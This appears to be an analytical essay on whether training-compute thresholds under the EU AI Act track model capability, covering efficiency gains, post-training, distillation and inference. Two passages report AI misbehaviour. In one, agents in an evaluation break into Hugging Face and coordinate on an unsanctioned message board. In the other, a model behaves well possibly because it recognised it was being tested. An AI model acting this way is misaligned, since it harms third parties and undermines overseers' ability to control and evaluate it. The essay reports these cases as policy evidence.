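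The chart can't show how much of that improvement came from compute, because larger models are usually newer and so are also built with better algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, identify this as a common problem in the field. A regulator who only wants a filter doesn't need to know the cause, as long as training compute keeps growing as methods improve. But the filter gets worse when a developer improves its methods without training larger models.

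### From prediction error to particular abilities

The risks that concern the AI Office come from particular abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and training compute is a poorer guide to these. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks. That is enough to predict scores on existing benchmarks, but not to reliably predict how well a model will do on any single task.

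On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, although this trend sometimes reversed at still larger sizes. On others, performance seems to jump. Heim and Koessler attribute some of these jumps to tests that accept only a perfect result. If a problem has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such problems. At 95% per step it will solve 36%, and at 99% it will solve 82%. The model's accuracy on each step improves gradually, but the share of problems it solves stays near zero and then rises sharply.

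Developers also concentrate on different skills. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's general capability and used that estimate to predict its scores on individual tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Two developers could therefore use the same amount of compute and produce models that differ most in the ability a regulator is worried about.

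Even pre-training loss does not always track capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, because later training had improved them.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models recently began falling much faster, but their capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Part of the drop may reflect more or better training on code, since the sample is from a codebase.

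These limitations don't invalidate Heim and Koessler's filter, which is mainly meant to set aside the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. But they do mean that the AI Office can't use a compute figure to decide which dangers to look for in the remaining models.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers express a gain in algorithmic efficiency as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. The term is slightly misleading because it usually covers better training data too.

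In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI used data on 231 language models to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is a gain in efficiency of nearly threefold a year. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and the data ended before developers began to sell models that reason at length.

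To measure capability directly, researchers need a scale that covers several years, and single benchmarks are no use for this. Early models score close to zero on a hard test, and later ones score close to 100% on an easy test. Ho and colleagues, a group from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, solved this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

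score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and α determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Many of the models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, so a computer could find the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted all 1,324 scores from 179 models. The method resembles chess ratings, which let people compare players who have never played each other. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting had 2.65. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

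The next step was to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation included four models of different sizes built with the same algorithms and data, so compute explained most of the differences within it. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the most capable models of each period, leaving out distilled ones, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency follows from these two numbers:

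e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP by using 10^24 FLOP about 16 months later. A training-compute figure is therefore a poor guide to capability unless we also know when the model was trained. Compute is fairly good for ranking models of the same age, but a newer model may be more capable than an older one trained with several times as much compute.

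The central estimate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean that methods did not improve, while a factor of 50 would mean that the compute needed to match a given model falls from 10^25 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP in one year.

Most of this uncertainty comes from k. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of about 5 and 4 times, but Llama 3.1 implies about 20 times. Its larger versions gained less from their extra compute, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. The researchers could not explain the difference and were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to exclude it. All three generations also come from one company, whose models may not be typical.

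Ho and colleagues also tracked the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable ones, and got a central estimate of about ninefold per year. In both cases they had to assume that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, because they lacked the data to test this.

That assumption is probably wrong. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture of experts improves efficiency by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25 FLOP.

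Small experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of publicly known training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than double each year.

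| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Compute needed for a given loss, 2012–2023 | Nearly 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | Most capable models of each period | About 6 times (range 1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues, alternative | Most efficient models of each period | About 9 times (range 3 to 40) |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | Nearly 2 times |

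The lowest figure comes from the cleanest experiment but is the least relevant to the Act. Patel and Han's runs used a millionth of the threshold compute, and they left out post-training and any techniques the leading companies keep secret. The higher figures cover the models relevant to the Act but depend on a weak estimate of k. A regulator can be fairly confident that the compute needed for a given capability falls substantially every year, but shouldn't base a precise formula on a sixfold rate.

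### What Anthropic disclosed about its models

Estimates like these depend on knowing how much compute developers used, which the leading companies rarely publish. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed some of this information through its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led one of the first major studies of scaling laws in 2020. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

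A forum post, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), quotes the article as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than that figure. It also reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the totals include post-training. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the later stages.

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is well below 10^26 but still at six times the Act's threshold of 10^25, so these figures don't show that frontier models have fallen below the threshold. The word "most" also allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models may have used more. But the disclosure shows that a developer can advance the frontier with far less compute than well-informed outsiders expected.

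Nesov's own estimate illustrates how outsiders can go wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained the Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. After the disclosure, Nesov changed these assumptions to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The design formula from the JRC study gives:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

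6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimated total falls by a factor of four, though neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. An error in the parameter count affects the estimate twice, because outsiders usually infer the amount of training data from the model's size. Nesov had also assumed 8-bit arithmetic and now thinks 16-bit is more likely, which would roughly halve the number of operations the same chips could perform in the same time.

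The main public source for training-compute figures is Epoch AI's database. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents the data, Epoch uses the developer's figure if there is one and otherwise estimates compute, for example from the hardware. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch considers notable have no figure. Many of these, Our World in Data notes, are the newest leading models, which are the ones the upper tier is meant to cover.

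The Commission relies less on outside estimates of training compute than most regulators do, because it can demand the actual figures from providers. But it still needs estimates to find models whose providers never notified it and to judge how many models a given threshold would cover. If the estimates are too high, the Commission may pursue developers who are below the threshold and overestimate how many notifications it will receive.

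The Commission could also mistake efficiency for dishonesty when it checks models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. If it judges what is normal from inflated estimates, an honest developer with a figure like Anthropic's will appear to be underreporting its compute. Inflated figures for recent models would also distort research on efficiency, because researchers would attribute gains from better methods to compute and so underestimate how fast methods had improved.

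The best remedy is for the Commission to use data it already has a right to see. The AI Office could use the compute figures and evaluation results of providers in the upper tier to work out how compute relates to capability for the models that matter most, and publish the findings without revealing any one company's compute total.

### Do developers reinvest the savings?

Supporters of compute thresholds respond to the problem of efficiency by noting that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models instead of spending less (Erben et al.). If a new method makes training three times as efficient, a company that wants to lead will use the same compute, or more, and get a better model. The most capable models would then still be the ones trained with the most compute, even though the compute needed for any fixed capability keeps falling.

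The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, while methods were also improving quickly. Epoch's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is roughly 25 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, released about two years earlier.

Kaplan's figures fit the reply less well. A company that had matched Llama 3.1 405B's training compute in July 2024 and then increased its own 4.3-fold each year would have reached about 7 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2026. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a seventh of that, and some of them still advanced the frontier. Anthropic may have followed the trend with its largest models, but evidently not every advance required that much compute.

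*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic did buy far more compute, as the reply predicts, but much of it must have gone to things other than the final training runs of these models.

Serving customers is one such use, and research is another. Researchers use compute to test which of their ideas work, according to Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress in methods is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling the compute for experiments would then speed up progress by about 37% with the same labour. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

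This kind of reinvestment makes the threshold less effective. A company that spends its savings on a larger training run raises the model's official compute count. If it spends them on experiments instead, it may find methods that lower the count of its next model, and under the Commission's rules, abandoned experiments don't count towards any model. The reply is therefore sound about how much compute companies buy, but weaker about the count that Article 51 uses.

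## What the count misses when training methods change

A developer can also make a model more capable after most of the training compute has been used. The developer can refine the model with a comparatively short second stage of training, copy skills from a stronger model, or let the finished model work longer on each task. Each method may raise capability a great deal while adding little or nothing to the official count.

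### Post-training and reinforcement learning

Pre-training gives a model a lot of knowledge that it uses unreliably. Suppose a pre-trained model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem one time in ten. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt thousands of such problems, uses software to check the answers, and adjusts the parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. After enough rounds, the model may succeed eight times in ten. This stage can be short compared with pre-training because it mostly trains the model to use knowledge from pre-training more reliably.

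DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, was an early sign of how much this stage could matter. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, about 20% of R1's compute went to post-training. For comparison, they put one round of fine-tuning on example answers for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at about 1% of its pre-training compute. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a sparse model with 37 billion active parameters that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The design formula gives:

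6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If pre-training was 80% of the total, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the Act's threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues write that post-training, the other 20%, improved the model's reasoning out of proportion to the compute it used, though they warn that one model may not be typical. They add that a year earlier they would not have expected a developer to use so much compute on post-training.

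Improving a narrow skill can take far less extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a standard test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of its original training compute. A model a tenth of that size reached 63% with similar methods. Strong performance on the test, about 80%, had previously required models with around 34 billion parameters. These gains came from training on synthetic solutions to one kind of problem, so they don't show that the small models became better at anything else.

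The best figures for frontier models come from data that Kaplan published in December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the data by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the pre-training loss of four OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI set its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

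| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than either but scored 12 points below o3. These differences are large, because when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete.

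*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) relays OpenAI's report that it increased reinforcement learning compute by another factor of ten when it developed o3. OpenAI also let the model reason for longer before answering, so part of o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o comes from inference, but the scores can't show how much.

Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The faster pace may not extend to every skill. Epoch AI notes that reinforcement learning suits tasks with answers that are easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking, one of the upper tier's risks, is easy to practise in this way because an attack on a computer system either works or fails. It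 is much harder to check automatically whether a model has manipulated someone.

By 2026, some developers were using far more compute for this stage. Kourabi and Patel (2026), two industry analysts, wrote in January that major gains in capability were coming from increases in reinforcement learning compute. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that it had used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a blog post by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports this disclosure and claims that post-training compute now exceeds pre-training compute at frontier labs generally, but one company's programming model is weak evidence for that.

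Other projects still use relatively little compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two models made by further training existing ones, uses the Commission's hardware method to estimate 4.60 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model and 1.63 × 10^23 for the smaller. The figures include chips used only to run other models that judged the answers. Even the larger total is under 5% of the Act's threshold.

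The Commission counts post-training compute, so a developer can't avoid the threshold just by moving work to that stage. But the same spending adds fewer FLOP to the count in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pre-training and only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. At the midpoints of those ranges, a month of chip time adds half as many FLOP in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. A developer that shifts its budget towards reinforcement learning could therefore spend the same amount, get a more capable model and report a lower total.

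### Distillation

Finding out how to solve a hard problem takes much more computation than learning from a good solution. Distillation takes advantage of this difference by training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model, which itself took a great deal of computation to train.

The teacher model may generate worked solutions, and the student model is then trained on them as it would be on solutions written by people. If the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities for each next word, the student can also be trained to match those. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, while probabilities of 70% for one word, 25% for another and almost nothing for the rest also show which alternatives were reasonable, so the student learns more from each example.

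Suppose a developer has a student with 20 billion parameters, pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. The teacher writes 100 billion tokens of worked solutions, and the student trains on them:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating the solutions | 4 × 10^22 |
| Training the student on them | 1.2 × 10^22 |

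Distillation adds about 4% to the student's count, bringing it to roughly an eighth of the threshold. The Commission does not include the 10^26 FLOP used to train the teacher.

It is harder to establish how close the student comes to its teacher. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student "nearly as capable as the teacher model" that stays below 10^25 FLOP, but it presents this as a possible strategy and gives no measurements. The small models that did well on GSM8K are better evidence, since their synthetic training data came from other models. But Erben and colleagues write that small models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different subjects, and mention early research that found a marked improvement at around 1.6 billion parameters.

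A distilled model is thus more likely to match its teacher in one field than in all of them. It may score unremarkably on a broad index yet have the one skill that worries a regulator. If the teacher is in the upper tier, its provider should already have tested for that skill, which gives the AI Office some warning. But the student's developer may be a different company, and it may not copy the teacher's safeguards.

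Small models are also harder to supervise after release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how regulators could govern AI in use, points out that developers can compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. No cloud company then sees how people use them.

### Inference compute

Inference can change a model's capability without further training. Ansari compares the Act with the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach to frontier AI, and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference.

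The simplest method is to let the model write out a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Another is to make many attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. Repeated attempts only help if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for many dangerous tasks. For example, an attacker who generates 100 programs to break into a computer needs only one that works.

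A model that can search the web, run code or read whole books alongside a question doesn't have to rely on what it memorised in training. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives the example of a user who supplies sensitive biological data in a long prompt, which could make the amount of training compute irrelevant to the danger.

Developers also build agents, programs that let a model plan, act, check the result and continue. Many agents can run together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Testing one agent alone would not reliably show what hundreds can do together.

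These methods use surprisingly little computation by the standards of training. Suppose a thousand agents run on a model with 100 billion active parameters, and each generates ten million tokens:

2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.02% of 10^25, so adding the compute for one such project to the model's training total would barely change it. Adding the compute for all the inference customers ever run could change it a lot, but the total would then mostly measure how popular the model is.

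Estimates of the benefit vary widely. Hooker cites 2023 research that estimated five- to twentyfold gains from a set of such methods. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP when the model gives a single quick answer might need only 10^24 with heavy use of inference, but this hundredfold saving is an illustration rather than a measured result.

More inference doesn't help with a task that a model has no chance of solving in a single attempt, because repeated attempts will fail too. Epoch AI finds that when a model can already solve a task sometimes, extra inference often improves its results with less compute than extra reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that no amount of inference would have let it solve before, so training still determines much of what a model can do.

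Erben and colleagues would exclude inference compute from a threshold for developers because they expect downstream companies to apply inference-time techniques. This is accurate for a customer who builds an agent from someone else's model, but less accurate for the leading developers, which train their models to reason at length and sell them that way. The better reason to exclude inference is that a provider has to estimate its total compute before training, when it cannot know how much users will later spend on a single task.

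### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, made the best-known argument against compute thresholds, concluding that in their current form they were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, the company behind the lab, published a shorter version for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), which argues that compute is not the same as capability and that capability is not the same as risk. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them.

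Hooker shows that the best models with at most 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard improved from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. Some small models outperformed models more than ten times their size. For example, Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B. She attributes much of this improvement to better data, fine-tuning, distillation and other methods that add little training compute.

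These comparisons use parameter counts, not training compute. By the design formula, training a model with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23, so the smaller model uses more compute. Part of the trend Hooker describes may come from developers training small models for much longer. Her examples refute the idea that bigger models are always better, but they are weaker evidence against a FLOP threshold.

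She is more persuasive about risk. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but both problems appear in models far below 10^25 FLOP. Different kinds of models also need different amounts of compute. Multilingual models generally need more, so a single threshold could burden developers for serving more people. Models of biological sequences need much less. The 2023 US executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for them, and one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly being more dangerous than earlier ones.

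Hooker also objects that the count applies to one model, while harm usually comes from a whole system. Several modest models with access to tools may do together what none could do alone. The Hugging Face incident, two years later, makes this objection look stronger.

Extra compute may reduce one component of risk while increasing another. 机器之心 reports more recent data from Anthropic, which scored four models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intended, in automated tests. The models went through post-training at the same time. The scores fell as the pre-trained models got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, and lower is better. Kaplan considers this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Even if the result holds, a stronger model that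 misbehaves less often can do more damage when it does, or when a person misuses it.

How much of this counts against the Act depends on the threshold's purpose. Hooker's evidence on toxicity, privacy and biology shows that training compute is a poor general measure of how dangerous AI models are. But the upper tier has the narrower purpose of finding the most advanced general-purpose models so that someone examines them. Only the first half of her argument is a direct objection to using compute for that purpose.

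Erben and colleagues answer her mainly by pointing to the Commission's powers to designate models and lower the threshold. This answer is fair in principle, but in practice it depends on the AI Office noticing small models with unusual abilities.

### Do the cheaper methods still need an expensive base?

Defenders of compute thresholds argue, against critics like Hooker, that post-training, distillation and inference work well only if somebody has already done large-scale pre-training, so training compute still identifies the models that matter. Erben and colleagues call pre-training a "necessary foundation" for later methods. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, goes further and claims that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

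Small experiments support the more cautious version. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looks for the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20% in models with 50 million parameters and about 28% in models with 680 million. Most of the compute was still best used for pre-training, and larger budgets favoured larger models. But the best share for pre-training fell as models grew, and nobody knows whether that trend continues in models a thousand times bigger. If Cursor's disclosure is accurate, its share for reinforcement learning has already passed half.

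Transformer's version has not held up as well. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to the title of a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. The same title predicted that GPT-6 would probably reverse the decline in compute, and Epoch's later estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the highest in its database, fits that prediction. So compute fell while capability rose for one generation of OpenAI's models, and then both rose.

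According to 机器之心, Anthropic's pre-training loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Its strongest internal model, from November, reached 0.225. Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so these numbers can't be compared with those in the table above. As pre-training improved, the capability scores rose from 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for the internal model.

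Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A strong base model still matters, but developers can increasingly get one through better data and methods instead of more computation. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run or slowing its research.

The defenders' reply is also weak because a company doesn't have to pay for the base model itself. Once a developer publishes the weights of a large model, anyone can fine-tune it, distil it or build agents on it. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. Expensive pre-training may be necessary, but only one company has to do it, and the compute count is a much better guide to which company did it than to which will build the most capable product from the resulting model.

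Low training compute is still fairly good evidence that a general-purpose model is not among the world's best, provided it was not derived from a larger model. No developer has reached the frontier with a trivial amount of pre-training. Even DeepSeek-R1, the standard example of a cheap model, was built on more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, which is well beyond the reach of most universities and start-ups. The evidence is much weaker for models whose training compute is within about a factor of ten of the leaders'.

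### Noisy, falling behind or irrelevant

Critics of the training-compute count often conflate three claims: that it is noisy, that it is becoming outdated, and that it is irrelevant. Each claim needs different evidence and would justify a different change to the law.

The compute count is a noisy measure of capability. Models of about the same age and training compute can differ widely, with some better than expected and others worse. GPT-4.5 did poorly for its compute, o3 did well for its pre-training, and developers who use the same amount of compute produce models with different strengths. A first filter can tolerate this noise as long as it doesn't grow too large. The AI Office can correct errors by designating some models below the threshold and accepting rebuttals for some above it.

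A critic who says the count is falling behind has to show that a fixed number of FLOP produces more capability each year, or that leading models are moving towards the threshold or below it. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency support the first point. The evidence for the second is strong at 10^26 and weaker at 10^25. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises statements by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who says that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish also expects progress to accelerate as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

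DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of a model that came close to the frontier while using less training compute than the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Anthropic's disclosure does not establish whether any of its models also fell below the threshold. If some did, the presumption would already be missing models at the frontier.

The claim that training compute is irrelevant to capability is much stronger. To establish it, a critic would have to take models released at about the same time, with training compute ranging from perhaps 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and show that compute hardly helps to predict which are the most capable. Comparing only the leading models, such as Anthropic's best and OpenAI's best, isn't enough, because both companies train on a scale that few others can afford. Similarly, height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most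 points, because nearly all of them are tall, but it still helps in guessing who in a city plays professionally.

Even most critics do not make this claim. Ansari calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", yet still considers thresholds useful for picking out models to examine more closely. Hooker wants regulators to stop relying on compute alone and to adjust any threshold automatically as models change, which would make little sense if compute carried no information. The claim would become credible if developers began to produce leading general-purpose models with 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP and without relying on a larger model. One such release would not be enough to establish it, but several from different developers in the same year probably would be.

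## Where to set the threshold and which way to move it

Any compute threshold will put some harmless models in the upper tier and leave some dangerous ones out. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common, and the two errors harm different people.

### Who pays for each error

If the threshold is too low, the provider of a harmless model has to carry out all the upper tier's duties, even though the model needs none of them. Many of these duties cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden developers just above the threshold most. Erben and colleagues expect a low threshold to hinder innovation and market access, particularly for smaller developers and for research institutions that deploy their models outside research. European customers also lose out if a provider decides to keep its model out of the EU.

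If the threshold is too high, providers save money, but most of the harm falls on others who had no part in the decision, such as a hospital whose computers an attacker breaks into with a model's help. Providers therefore have a clear reason to lobby for a higher threshold, while the people who might be harmed don't know that they are at risk and rarely lobby.

The Act provides remedies both when the threshold catches a harmless model and when it misses a dangerous one, but the first error is much easier to correct. The provider of a harmless model in the upper tier knows about the problem, has the evidence and has a strong incentive to send the Commission a rebuttal. When a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to tell the Commission, so the AI Office must find the model before the Commission can designate it. This is a reason to err toward a lower threshold, provided the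 Commission decides rebuttals quickly.

### Two calculations with opposite results

Suppose the Commission wanted the threshold to mark a fixed level of capability, namely what a developer could achieve with 10^25 FLOP in a given year. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the same capability two years later would need only:

10^25 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose instead that the Commission wanted the threshold to stay the same distance behind the largest training runs. If those grow 4.5-fold a year, then after two years the threshold should be:

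10^25 × 4.5^2 ≈ 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP

The results differ by a factor of about 730, and each further year would multiply the gap by 27. With lower assumed growth rates the gap is smaller, but the first threshold still falls and the second still rises. If efficiency only doubles each year, the first falls to 2.5 × 10^24. If the largest runs only triple each year, the second rises to 9 × 10^25. The Commission therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before it can choose even a rough number.

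A threshold of 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP would be less than three times the figure the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the two tiers would nearly merge. It would also cover many old models. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, released in April 2024, used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and was never near the frontier. A new model trained with the same compute may be far more capable, but both would be above the threshold. The Commission could apply the lower number only to models developed after a certain date, though Erben and colleagues, who mention this option, consider it a significant complication.

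The Act's wording supports tracking the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues also recommend using the threshold to identify the most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly difficult to track a fixed level of capability. They would rely on other legal tools when older capabilities spread to models trained with less compute, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort.

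Even a law aimed only at frontier models doesn't necessarily need a rising threshold. The Act defines the frontier by capability, which tracks the size of the largest training runs only if the best models keep using the most compute. If developers improve their best models without using more compute, the threshold should stay where it is, even if the largest runs keep growing.

Given the purpose of the upper tier's duties, the threshold should arguably correspond to a fixed level of danger, since a dangerous model doesn't become safe when better ones overtake it. Erben and colleagues note that a higher threshold could be justified if society adapts, for instance by using other AI models for defence. But a single compute threshold covers every risk, so it can't be raised only for those that society has learned to manage.

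### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

In a list that runs to about mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP. It couldn't rule out that another 22 did too. To find candidates, its researchers reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of public leaderboards, and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face.

They gave a compute estimate for 25 of the 33. Sorting those estimates shows how many of the models various thresholds would cover:

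| Threshold (FLOP) | Models covered, out of 25 | Examples of models that this step removes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 25 | None |
| 2 × 10^25 | 16 | Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large |
| 5 × 10^25 | 6 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10^26 | 2 | GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra |

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

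Many of the other figures are also rough. When a developer published too little, the researchers often worked backwards from the model's benchmark scores. When they tested this method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nine of the 25 estimates are below 2 × 10^25, so errors of that size could put several of those models on the other side of the Act's threshold. For example, Inflection-2.5's developer said the model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed it at 10^25 anyway, because it did better than an earlier model trained with that much compute.

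The list doesn't exactly match the upper tier. It includes models that their developers may not offer in the EU, and one that Meta was still training. It also includes three video generators, which may not be general-purpose models, although the Commission's guidelines now treat the ability to turn text into video as one sign of generality. But Epoch AI counts a model and its fine-tuned versions once, and it can't count unannounced models.

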